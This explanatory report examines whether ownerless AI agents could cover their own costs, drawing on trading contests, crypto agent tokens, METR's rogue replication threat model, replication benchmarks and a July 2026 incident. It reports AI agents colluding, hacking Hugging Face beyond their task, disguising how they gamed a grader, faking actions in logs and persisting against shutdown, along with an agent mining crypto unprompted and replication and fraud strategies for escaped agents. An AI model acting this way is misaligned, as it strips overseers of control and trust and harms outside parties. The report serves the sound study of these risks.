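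The companies provided the starting money, the premises, the accounts and the labor, and their staff could step in whenever something went wrong. Claudius would break even only if its profit on snacks also covered the cost of the models and the people who restocked the shelves. The newsroom losses are a bigger concern for an ownerless agent, because every stranger it deals with has a reason to try the same tricks.

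### Trading with real money

A trading agent needs capital, but it doesn't have to please customers, and it doesn't need a bank account if it has its own crypto wallet. To cover running costs of $800 a month, an agent with $10,000 must make 8 percent every month after fees, which hardly any professional investor can sustain. An agent with $1 million needs to make less than 0.1 percent a month.

In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model gained about 5 percent. The other four lost between 31 and 63 percent, and the six together lost more than a quarter of their money. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) lists the capital as Nof1's own, so losing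 most of its stake did not leave a model unable to pay for inference.

Yu and colleagues also cite longer studies with similar results. In one, most language models failed to beat buying American shares and holding them for four months. Another covered American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and found that a model's general intelligence did not carry over to trading. These studies used 2025 models. Newer models may trade better, but competitors who rent them would also trade better.

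People are already letting agents trade for them. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites a July 2026 filing in which the brokerage Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 accounts for AI agents, holding more than $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each. The review notes that this count includes every account opened, whether or not it is active or profitable. An agent with $1,000 would need to make 80 percent a month to cover an $800 monthly bill, but these agents don't have to support themselves, because they trade for customers who supply the money.

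A rich agent could meet the break-even condition on interest alone. At 4 percent interest, $240,000 earns $9,600 a year, or $800 a month. An agent given that much could cover its costs indefinitely without any trading skill, as long as those costs didn't rise.

### Where Truth Terminal's money came from

Truth Terminal, the chatbot whose posts a human had to copy onto X, became famous as an AI millionaire in late 2024. Its money came from speculation on its fame and from a gift of $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yu and colleagues call this payment a private investment, but Andreessen described it as an unconditional grant and received no share of any profits.

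The larger sums came from GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency that Truth Terminal promoted. Someone else created the coin in October 2024, and people sent some to a wallet associated with the chatbot. Truth Terminal's posts attracted attention that raised the coin's price, and the wallet's contents became worth more than $1 million on paper without the chatbot selling anyone a service.

Andy Ayrey, who created Truth Terminal, controls its wallets and has said he wants a legal entity to hold its assets on its behalf. Truth Terminal therefore has an owner, even if Ayrey chooses to spend the money as he thinks it would want. He also ran the chatbot, so its wealth doesn't show that it could have kept itself running without him.

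Yu and colleagues put the assets under the agent's management at only $17,485 on 30 November 2025. That figure may not cover every wallet, since they say they had no blockchain addresses to verify its trades. They estimate that its treasury had lost money overall, while the coin's holders had gained $24.1 million as a group. Only about 36 percent of holders made a profit, 54 percent made a loss, and the median result was a loss of one cent.

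### What the survey of 1,900 projects found

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, the IC3 survey that The Defiant summarized, bases its finding about autonomous trading on a small sample. Yu and colleagues began with about 1,900 crypto projects that a market data site had tagged as AI, and found 1,035 that fit their definition of an investment agent. They examined 10 of these closely, favoring the largest of each type, and say the sample isn't statistically representative.

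Only three of the 10 traded with pooled money. Two moved deposits between interest-bearing accounts and similar products, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the 10 had public wallet addresses, but even then the researchers could not tell whether software had started a transaction or a person had signed it. The paper therefore shows that outsiders usually can't check who made the trades, not that humans made them. Trusted execution environments could help with this.

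The researchers also interviewed core contributors to the two leading platforms for building such agents. The team behind ElizaOS said "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team at Virtuals Protocol, where people had launched more than 17,000 agents, said most were basic connections to other services and few could carry out advanced trades. Both platforms profit from enthusiasm about agents, which makes these admissions more believable. Yu and Sui work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works for the blockchain company Ava Labs, so the researchers aren't obvious skeptics either.

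For gains and losses, Yu and colleagues studied 11 projects on the Solana blockchain and 925,323 wallets that held their tokens. They treated any increase in a wallet's daily balance as a purchase at that day's price and any decrease as a sale, then added the gain or loss on tokens it still held. By the end of February 2026:

- 62 percent of the wallets had lost money, 28 percent had made some, and the rest were exactly even.
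- The top 1 percent of winning wallets, 2,590 in all, had made $1.81 billion, or 81 percent of all gains. They were fewer than 0.3 percent of all the wallets.
- The wallets together had lost $191.7 million after subtracting losses from gains.
- The projects' own treasuries were $34.3 million ahead in total, though several had lost money.

The finding that most holders lost money is more reliable than the net loss, which depends heavily on a few very large wallets. Multiplying the average loss by the number of holders shows that one project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million of the net loss, although it had fewer than 10,000 holders. A single wallet there lost $56.7 million. Some of these losses may not be real, because the method can't distinguish a purchase from a gift. If a founder received free tokens at the peak and the price then collapsed, the method would count a large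 loss.

The treasury figure is no better a measure of what agents can earn. The largest project, Eliza, had $23 million under management at its peak but $138,957 on 30 November 2025. Yu and colleagues also say that identifiable teams or DAOs operated all 10 agents in their sample. Even if some of the software traded without help, people had set it up and could decide what happened to the proceeds.

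An agent's token can be worth far more than the agent's work. Axelrod's token reached a total value of $22.7 million, although the agent's treasury never held more than $2,244. An agent that had kept 1 percent of such a token and sold it at the peak would have raised $227,000, enough to cover costs of $800 a month for more than 23 years. Selling after a 93 percent fall, the average for these tokens, would have raised less than $16,000, enough for about 20 months.

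Speculation can therefore pay an agent's bills. But it mainly benefits those who sell early, and the money comes from buyers who expect the price to rise. The token prices of most projects in the study peaked within a few months of each other. A token launched after that would have attracted much less interest, however well its agent worked.

### Has any agent paid its own bills?

None of these trials, contests or crypto projects has produced accounts showing that an agent covered its inference, hosting and fees from its own sales for several months. Qu and colleagues give one example of service income, an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would make about $870 a month, just enough to cover the $800 in the first example. But one week is too short to show that the agent can support itself, and the platform that paid for the posts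 could change its rules.

The agent earned about 10 cents a post, which at Fable 5.2's prices buys 2,500 output tokens, or roughly 1,900 words. A longer post would lose money even if the agent had no other costs. A cheaper model would use less of the 10 cents, and might be good enough for posts that few people read closely.

A convincing test would need a list of every payment to the agent and every bill, including those that somebody else paid. A public wallet shows only part of this. The developer could pay for the model with a credit card, and the operator of the Solana agent described earlier pays its transaction fees. The developer could also buy the agent's services from a second wallet to make it look popular. The record would have to include some bad months, with nobody topping up the balance.

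Without such a record, an agent funded by a gift can look like one that covers its costs with its own earnings. Andreessen's $50,000, if it held its value, would pay bills of $800 a month for more than five years. Anyone watching the wallet would see the agent pay on time, even if it never had a customer.

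## Agents that escape their developers and support themselves

An agent that escaped from its developer would lose access to the developer's computers and budget. To keep running, it would have to find its own money and computers while people tried to shut it down. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, examined how this might happen in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024.

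### METR's argument

The argument is a chain of four steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. A model gets loose. Somebody might steal or publish its weights, or the model might copy them out itself.
2. The loose agents obtain money and computing power, by lawful work or by crime.
3. They spend their surplus on more copies, and the population grows.
4. The population resists shutdown by spreading across many hidden sites.

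For the second step, METR looked at business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. It estimated that agents with 5 percent of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also considered populations of agents running on roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia processors that were then standard for AI work. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year, which the estimated fraud revenue could plausibly cover.

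The 5 percent share is the weakest part of the estimate, because escaped agents would have to compete with human criminals, who can rent or download similar models. The agents would also keep less than their victims lost, since banks can recall some fraudulent transfers and whoever launders the money takes a cut.

METR saw no decisive barrier to growth on this scale, but its authors disagreed about how much the threat mattered. It gave the threat lower priority than other dangers, and there is a good case for that ranking. Anyone who obtained the weights of such a capable model could misuse it, probably with more money and better access to computers than an escaped copy would have. A model that stayed inside its developer's data centers could also do harm there without having to pay for computing power.

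METR has since studied that last possibility, which it calls a rogue deployment. Discussing METR's report, the podcast host Robert Wiblin explains that training rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem, which encourages the models to use whatever means they can find. METR saw agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules about replication while models have been getting better at the skills involved. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In 2024 Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that no longer required those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category,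 so it no longer delays a release.

### The race between copying and shutdown

Qu and colleagues reduce the third and fourth steps to one condition. A line of copies persists when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where the first term is the rate at which new working copies start and the second is the rate at which hosts, police or anyone else removes them.

Suppose there are 100 copies of an escaped agent. Each earns $100 a month more than it spends, and setting up another copy costs $1,000. Each copy can pay for a new one every ten months, so the population adds 10 percent a month. If people remove 8 percent a month, the population grows by 2 percent a month and reaches about 161 after two years. If they remove 12 percent, it shrinks to about 62 over the same period.

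A single escaped copy would be in much more danger than these averages suggest. If the copying rate stays at 10 percent and the removal rate at 8 percent, a line that starts with one copy has an 80 percent chance of eventually dying out, because somebody may well remove the first copy before it can pay for a second. If ten copies escape and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 11 percent.

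Copies of an escaped agent probably wouldn't survive or fail independently. If they all behaved alike, a cloud company that learned to recognize one could close all the copies' accounts at once. A larger population would also be easier to notice. The agents could split into small groups that used different hosts and shared nothing, but each group would then have to find its own customers and solve its own problems.

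Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out, because copies can spread across providers and countries. That is probably right, but under their own condition, imperfect controls can still make the number of copies fall. In the example, raising removals from 8 to 12 percent a month turns growth into decline, even though most copies survive each month.

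### Copying the model or only the agent

How easily people can remove an agent's copies depends on what the agent copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, including the model's weights, the application code and the software environment needed to run it. But many agents consist only of instructions, a memory and code that sends requests to a model on another company's computers. Such an agent can copy itself without copying the weights.

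| What the agent copies | What the new copy needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, memory and code | An ordinary server and an account with a model's supplier | The supplier, for every copy that uses its model; each host, for the copies it runs |
| The same, plus an open-weight model | A server with enough AI processors | Each host |
| The same, plus a developer's private weights | A way past the developer's security, and usually many more processors | Each host |

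The first kind of copy is small and cheap, but the model's supplier can cut it off. The copy might keep accounts with several suppliers and switch when one account is closed, or fall back on an open-weight model, which would usually be weaker. In 2025 the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to external data in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

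An agent that runs its own copy of a model has much higher costs. One open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested ran on two H100s. At $2 an hour each, these would cost about $2,900 a month, more than three times the $800 in the earlier break-even examples. Several agents could share one copy of the weights and split the cost, but they would all fail if the host shut that copy down.

Open weights also make the first step of METR's chain easier. An agent built on a public model doesn't need to steal its weights, because it can download them again to each new machine. Some agents in the experiments by Air and colleagues did this unprompted, downloading the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from their current machine.

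### Income from crime

An escaped agent would have reasons to prefer crime to lawful work. A fraudster doesn't have to compete on price, pass a freelance platform's identity check or earn good reviews.

An agent could also turn to crime gradually. Qu and colleagues point out that a system optimizing for steady revenue may discover that illegal activities pay better, even if its developer intended a harmless business. Unlike most malicious software, which is usually static, an agent could refine a scam based on how victims responded. It could also hire people for physical work through platforms that already allow agents to do so. Qu and colleagues expect good alignment, meaning training that makes a model respect legal and ethical limits, to reduce the risk of this gradual change but not eliminate it.

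Crime can increase both a population's growth and its losses. If fraud raised each copy's surplus from $100 to $300 a month, the population could add 30 percent a month instead of 10. But victims complain to banks and police, and investigators share what they learn with hosts. If removals rose to 35 percent a month, the criminal population would shrink by 5 percent a month, while a lawful one that lost 8 percent would still grow by 2 percent. Crime is a better strategy for an agent only if the extra income adds more to growth than the extra enforcement takes away.

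During training, an experimental agent called ROME, from a lab associated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to and its task didn't require it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged the activity. The researchers considered the mining a side effect of training that rewards a model for good results. ROME was using its developer's processors, so the mining didn't make it less dependent on the lab.

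### RepliBench

Tests of replication mostly measure parts of METR's chain separately. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the abilities an agent would need to replicate on its own into four areas. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested leading models on them in early 2025, simulating banks, cloud companies and other services where possible.

| Area | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
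|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; failed the identity check |
| Obtaining the weights | Copy a model's weights to another server | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defenses |
| Replicating onto other computers | Deploy a copy that can deploy another copy | Could write programs that spread, but struggled to set up a reliable agent from scratch |
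| Persistence | Coordinate a network of machines and keep access to it | Weak |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on only the hardest versions. These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of attempts would have a 52 percent chance of passing. This is a sensible way to detect emerging abilities, but an escaped agent that botched a payment or alerted a host might not be able to try again.

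The scores could also understate what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute's announcement of *RepliBench* describes models that reported finishing a task without doing anything, and others that identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue.

Black and colleagues designed the benchmark mainly to show what models can't do. A model that can't do something replication requires probably can't replicate. This reasoning is weaker if someone helps the model. The models' failure at identity checks would matter much less if one person were willing to open an account for them, or if they used only sellers who accept cryptocurrency and don't ask for identification.

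On 11 of the 20 families, success rates rose from less than 5 percent for the best model from early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models by summer 2025. Models were still best at the early stages, such as getting money and computers, and weakest at installing themselves and staying installed. An agent with a 60 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world or that it would try to. At the time of its trends report, the institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

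### Copying from machine to machine in 2026

Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested most of the sequence as a single task in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a second computer, install a model and the software to run it as an agent there, and start it. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The last column of the table puts them back in.

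| Model | Success rate excluding refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they installed one of the Qwen models instead. In METR's terms, they showed they could spread a model but not that they could escape. The Qwen models did copy themselves. The refusals are also less reassuring for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing.

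Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to the smaller Qwen model on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it there.

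This was a single run. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first machine to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. For a population to grow, each copy has to make more than one successful copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a 6 percent success rate, one successful copy takes about 17 attempts on average, and defenders could notice any of the failed break-ins.

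Nobody defended the test machines. The researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness in each, added no further layers of security, and supplied the expensive processors that a copy needs. They also paid for the machines, so the copies didn't have to earn anything.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI systems. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about models as capable as Opus 4.6, but its main criticism still applies to the newer test. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues doubt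 that responsible researchers could ever get such evidence for the most dangerous abilities. Testing directly whether an agent can survive on the open internet would require releasing it there.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents provided some of this evidence by accident. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards turned down. The main one was an unreleased research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and a few agents refused.

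The agents were trying to do well on the test. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to get the answer to any task. They then spent days disguising how they had done it, because they expected the grader to check their methods. OpenAI's grader didn't check them, and OpenAI says the effort didn't improve the agents' scores.

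The agents completed only half of METR's first step, since they reached the internet but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. They didn't take the second step in an economic sense, because they earned no money, held no funds and rented no computing power. They used other people's machines without permission, running code on Hugging Face's servers and in a customer's account on another platform. But these machines didn't host the models, so the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers for every decision. They also didn't multiply by copying themselves to new hosts.

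The agents came closer to the fourth step. About one in five looked into tampering with their records, and investigators found faked actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, they turned back to OpenAI's systems and continued until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged them and the company began shutting them down.

Slow detection explains much of this persistence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI has since estimated that the safeguards on its public products make this kind of attack more than a hundred times less likely. It also says its system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging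 Face if the system had been on. These are the company's own estimates, and they wouldn't apply to an agent whose developer had deliberately omitted the safeguards.

Outside investigators have checked only part of what happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review did not cover the final six days, when the agents were back inside OpenAI's systems. The investigators also had to leave much of the transcript analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

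Wallets, automated payments and rented computers are all on sale, so ITWeb concludes that the remaining gap between these agents and self-sovereign ones is a matter of "procurement, not research". But an agent would also need to make a reliable profit, and even agents with human help have yet to show that they can. An escaped agent would have to do so while hosts and investigators searched for it.

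Sourbut (2026) says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems. He considers full escape still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most serious cases or trace them to their source. A hosting company also has little reason to check who a customer is if the bills are paid on time.

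## How large a share of economic activity they could capture

No ownerless agent has yet shown that it can cover its own costs, so such agents' share of the economy today is probably close to zero. If some of them began to earn a reliable surplus, they could reinvest all of it, because nobody would have a right to withdraw it. The share they could reach would depend on how fast their money grew compared with everyone else's, and on the total against which that share is measured.

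### Payments, production and wealth

The agents' share of economic activity can be measured by transactions (payments), value added (production), or wealth (what they hold at a given moment). Suppose one agent buys $100 of data and computing and sells the result to a second agent for $120. The second agent turns it into a report, which a company buys for $130. The three payments add up to $350. The agents' value added, meaning what they sold minus what they bought from other businesses, is $30. If they spend $25 of that on wages for a person who checks the report, their wealth rises by $5.

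Payment totals are the easiest of the three to inflate. Two agents that send the same $100 back and forth 1,000 times a day generate $100,000 of transactions and produce nothing. Payment records also rarely show whether the payer has an owner. Even the total for all agents is uncertain. Wu lists the amount of agent activity among the basic facts that still need independent measurement.

The market value of AI tokens is no better a guide. In May 2026 Wu put the token of Virtuals Protocol, an agent-building platform, at $500 million to $800 million, and the token of Bittensor, a network that rewards people for supplying AI computing, at $3.4 billion. Those valuations reflect buyers' hopes for the networks, and the buyers are mostly people. Bittensor's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $43 million, and its leading sub-network paid out 20 to 40 times more in token rewards than it earned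 from customers. DAO treasuries are also a poor guide, because people can direct most of the money in them.

Ownerless agents could handle a large share of payments, and even of production, while passing nearly all their revenue to their suppliers of computing power. Their wealth is therefore the best measure of how much they could come to control.

### The nearest thing to a published estimate

No one seems to have published a forecast of what share of payments, production or wealth ownerless agents will have by any particular date. The closest work is theoretical. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual" economy in which people and autonomous AI systems both accumulate capital, and the AI-owned share eventually approaches 100 percent.

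In one model, production needs physical capital, such as chips, robots, ordinary machines and buildings, and instructions from people or AI that tell the capital what to do. Once AI can do every essential task, instructions become plentiful and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Physical capital's share of income then rises toward 100 percent. The share going to human work falls toward zero, as does the share going to AI software, possibly after a temporary boom.

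Growiec and colleagues then drop the assumption that people own everything and suppose that AI systems begin to keep the proceeds of their own work. Companies under competitive pressure might give them that authority, the law might grant it, or the systems might take it. In this scenario, the systems use the money to buy their own physical capital, and the older human economy's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

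This result depends on the assumption that the human part of the dual economy runs on human thinking, with AI as a tool at most. If people could put fully autonomous AI in charge of their own factories and chips, their capital might grow as fast as the AI systems' capital, and the human share would not have to vanish.

### How long it would take to reach 1 percent

Let R be the ratio of ownerless wealth to owned wealth, meaning everything that people hold directly or through companies, foundations and governments. If both kinds of wealth grow at steady rates, then after t years

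R(t) = R(0) × e^((g_ownerless − g_owned − L) × t)

Each g is a yearly growth rate after running costs, taxes and spending. L is the fraction of ownerless wealth that agents lose each year to theft, seizure and shutdown. Only the gap between the rates affects R, so it doesn't matter how fast the world economy grows.

AllMind AI's *The world is awash in wealth but starved for productivity*, a short news summary, puts global wealth near $600 trillion. Nobody has measured ownerless wealth, and $1 billion is a generous guess. From that starting point, its share of global wealth would have to grow about 6,000-fold to reach 1 percent. That would take about 87 years if ownerless wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than other wealth, and 17 years if it grew 50 points faster. A lower estimate of global wealth changes these times little. At $500 trillion, the share would have to grow 5,000-fold,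 which would take 85 years with the 10-point advantage and still about 17 with the 50-point advantage.

| Yearly advantage after losses | Years to 1% of all wealth | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | Never |
| 3.8 points | 229 | 292 | 350 |
| 10 points | 87 | 111 | 133 |
| 25 points | 35 | 44 | 53 |
| 50 points | 17 | 22 | 27 |

With a 50-point advantage, ownerless agents would need 17 years to own 1 percent of everything but only about 10 more to own half, so a small share would be weak evidence that the share will stay small. If they have $1 million today instead of $1 billion, reaching either share would take 69 years longer with a 10-point advantage and 14 years longer with a 50-point advantage.

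Losses can cancel the growth advantage of ownerless agents. Suppose their wealth would grow by 15 percent a year without losses, while owned wealth grows by 5 percent. If ownerless agents lose 10 percent of their wealth each year to hackers, courts and failed servers, the ratio of ownerless to owned wealth, R, stays constant. If they lose 12 percent, R halves about every 35 years, even though the surviving agents are still getting richer.

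The 3.8-point row comes from Sytsma (2025), *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND. Sytsma simulated two economies up to 2045, one in which AI agents can fully replace workers and one in which AI only assists them. The economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and the median difference was 2.6. The gap reached 25 points or more when agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. Sytsma assumes that the AI is safe and doesn't cover who receives the gains. The figures also compare two separate economies, whereas owned and ownerless agents would operate in the same one, where owners would benefit from the faster growth too.

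Berkshire Hathaway has one of the best long-term records of any investor and has paid only one dividend since Warren Buffett took it over in 1965. From 1965 to 2024 its shares returned 19.9 percent a year, compared with 10.4 percent for large American companies in general, so it grew about 140-fold relative to the market. A population of ownerless AI agents would need to match that growth and then grow more than 40-fold again.

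A 50-point advantage is also much easier to sustain on $1 million than on $1 trillion, because the most profitable opportunities are usually small. The amount agents can hold anonymously is limited too. All the world's cryptocurrency has been worth a few trillion dollars in recent years, less than 1 percent of the world's $600 trillion in wealth. Unless that market grew enormously, agents with 1 percent of the world's wealth would have to own land, companies or data centers, which appear in registers that governments can read.

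### Why ownerless wealth might grow faster

An ownerless agent pays no dividends and has no family to support or retirement to fund. The economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some people are permanently more patient than others, the most patient will eventually own all the capital. An agent that reinvests everything would be about as patient as an investor can be.

An AI agent might avoid tax. Fagan gives the example of a program that files simple tax returns. If nobody can trace its owner, its income may go untaxed, and it can undercut an identical program whose owner pays tax. Over time, customers who don't care about the difference would move to the untaxed program.

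These advantages are real but smaller than they sound. Suppose owned and ownerless capital both earn 10 percent a year. A 21 percent tax, the American federal rate for corporations, would take 2.1 percentage points of the owned capital's return, and its owners might spend another 3 points. The ownerless capital would grow 5.1 points faster each year and need about 170 years to reach a 1 percent share. It would lose some of this advantage if it lost money to thieves or had to pay middlemen or nominee directors. Wealthy people who reinvest nearly everything can also nearly match its growth, and many already do.

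Companies and foundations also don't die of old age, so having no heirs gives an ownerless agent no advantage over them. An agent can also fail by losing its keys or its host. If this happens to 3 percent of agents each year, only about 22 percent survive for 50 years. A failed agent's money is lost unless another copy has the key.

Easy copying is a better reason to expect agents to make a large share of transactions than to expect them to hold a large share of wealth. Qu and colleagues point out that self-sovereign agents can work continuously and copy themselves cheaply, and might dominate online markets for digital labor. But copying an agent doesn't copy its money. If an agent with $1 million makes nine copies and splits the balance equally among all ten, each has $100,000. The copies increase the total only if they find profitable work that the original had no time for, and they compete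 with each other for that work.

Crime may be the fastest way for ownerless agents to increase their share of wealth, because it brings in outside money and they need not wait for savings to compound. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* cites a 2011 United Nations report that authorities seize less than 1 percent of laundered criminal proceeds. The same report estimated the proceeds of all crime at roughly $2.1 trillion in 2009. If ownerless agents took 5 percent of that every year, they would receive $105 billion annually. If they kept it all and it grew only as fast as other wealth, they would hold 1 percent of total wealth after 57 years.

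That assumption is generous. Criminals pay suppliers, launderers and each other, and much of the $2.1 trillion comes from physical trades such as drugs, where an agent would need human partners who could steal from it. The low seizure rate also covers only seizures by police, not thefts by rival hackers, who might consider an agent without legal protection the safest target online. But the example shows that the growth model can understate how fast ownerless wealth grows if agents have a large outside source of money.

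### Why owned agents might stay ahead

A company can rent or download much the same models that an ownerless agent runs on, and use them with a bank account, enforceable contracts and borrowed money. Suppose a company's agent and an ownerless agent each have $1 million and find an investment that returns 12 percent. The company's agent borrows another $4 million at 7 percent and makes $320,000 after interest, a return of 32 percent. The ownerless agent can't borrow, because a lender would have nobody to sue, so it makes $120,000. Debt would also magnify losses in a bad year, but in most years the company's agent would increase its lead.

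Fagan, who is mainly concerned with who should own such agents, sets this difference aside and assumes that an autonomous AI could borrow on the same terms as its creator. That seems unlikely if the creator is unknown. Pearson describes wealth outside legal institutions as in many ways "trapped", since its holder can't buy property with it, enforce a contract or deposit it safely with an intermediary. Pearson thinks agents with human users may well remain dominant.

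Ownership also has disadvantages. Owners withdraw profits, change their minds and stop profitable projects. Their agents have to follow employment, privacy and sanctions laws that an anonymous agent might ignore. In businesses where legal compliance is expensive and reputation matters little, an ownerless agent may well have lower costs. In other businesses, an owned agent's access to courts and credit probably outweighs these disadvantages.

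Competition may also keep ownerless agents poor. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects some self-sovereign agents to freelance on platforms such as Upwork, in such numbers that they drive pay down to subsistence level. Pearson adds that the same competition raises the price of what agents need most, especially computing power, and concludes that agents gain no advantage from strengths they all share.

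In the earlier break-even example, an agent costs $800 a month to run and can earn $2,000. That profit would attract other agents with the same skills, and they would all cut their prices until each earned little more than $800 a month. Ten million such agents would take in at least $96 billion a year, a noticeable share of the world's transactions, but would save almost none of it. Most of the money would go to the owners of the chips and power stations. Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model, in which AI software's share of income falls toward zero while physical capital's share rises.

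This argument applies to agents that live by selling their labor. An agent that already has $10 million invested earns what other investors earn, no matter how little freelance work pays. Agents that saved before competition cut their income could therefore keep getting richer after newcomers had stopped making a profit. Ball thinks it is unclear how large this labor market will become, and can imagine futures with few self-sovereign agents or with vast numbers of them.

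### Who would release an agent that pays them nothing?

Ownerless wealth can grow only after someone gives up an agent or loses control of one. The three wallet arrangements that Qu and colleagues describe show how little most developers would gain from giving one up. For example, an agent might cost $5,000 to launch and then make a surplus of $1,000 a month.

- With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the full $1,000 and recovers the cost in five months.
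- With two wallets per agent, a developer who takes 30 percent of the surplus recovers the cost in 17 months.
- With independent wallets, the developer never recovers it.

Only the independent wallet creates an ownerless agent. Qu and colleagues argue that developers have a commercial reason to build self-sovereign agents, because an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform is harder to shut down and should earn more in the long run. That explains why a developer would make an agent hard for others to stop, but not why the developer would give up the profits.

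Some people would release ownerless agents without expecting a profit. Qu and colleagues compare them to the creators of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU, who released their work as an experiment. The comparison with Bitcoin is imperfect, because researchers believe its creator mined about a million of the early coins. The people Ball met who plan to release self-sovereign agents see it as performance art or are convinced that software can't be dangerous. Few people can afford to give an agent $100 million for such reasons, so these agents would probably start small.

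Escaping tax or liability is a stronger motive, and Fagan expects some creators to hide their connection to an agent for these reasons. But most would still want the money, so their agents would add to human wealth.

More ownerless wealth could come from accidents. Suppose agents someday manage $60 trillion for their owners, 1 percent of the owners die each year, and in 1 of every 100 of those cases the heirs can't get control of the agent. About $6 billion would become ownerless each year, or 0.001 percent of today's world wealth. At that rate, ownerless agents with no growth advantage would need 1,000 years to reach 1 percent. If they also lost 10 percent of their wealth each year relative to everyone else's, their share would level off at about 0.01 percent.

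Selection, however, favors agents that keep their surplus. If one family of agents passes half of its surplus to its developer and grows by 5 percent a year, while an independent family keeps all of its surplus and grows by 10 percent, the independent family will eventually be larger. But if it starts at one-hundredth of the size, it needs about 92 years to catch up. Governments could use that time to increase the independent family's losses. Fagan proposes bounties for capturing untraceable agents, which would give other people and their agents a reason to pursue these agents.

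### The dead hand

The idea of an owner that never dies and never spends its capital is much older than software, and lawmakers have repeatedly tried to stop such owners from accumulating too much. At the time of the Domesday survey in 1086, the church held about a quarter of England's land. A feudal lord normally collected a payment when a tenant died and an heir took over, and could manage the land if the heir was a child. A monastery never died, so a lord permanently lost this income when a tenant gave land to one. People called such ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand".

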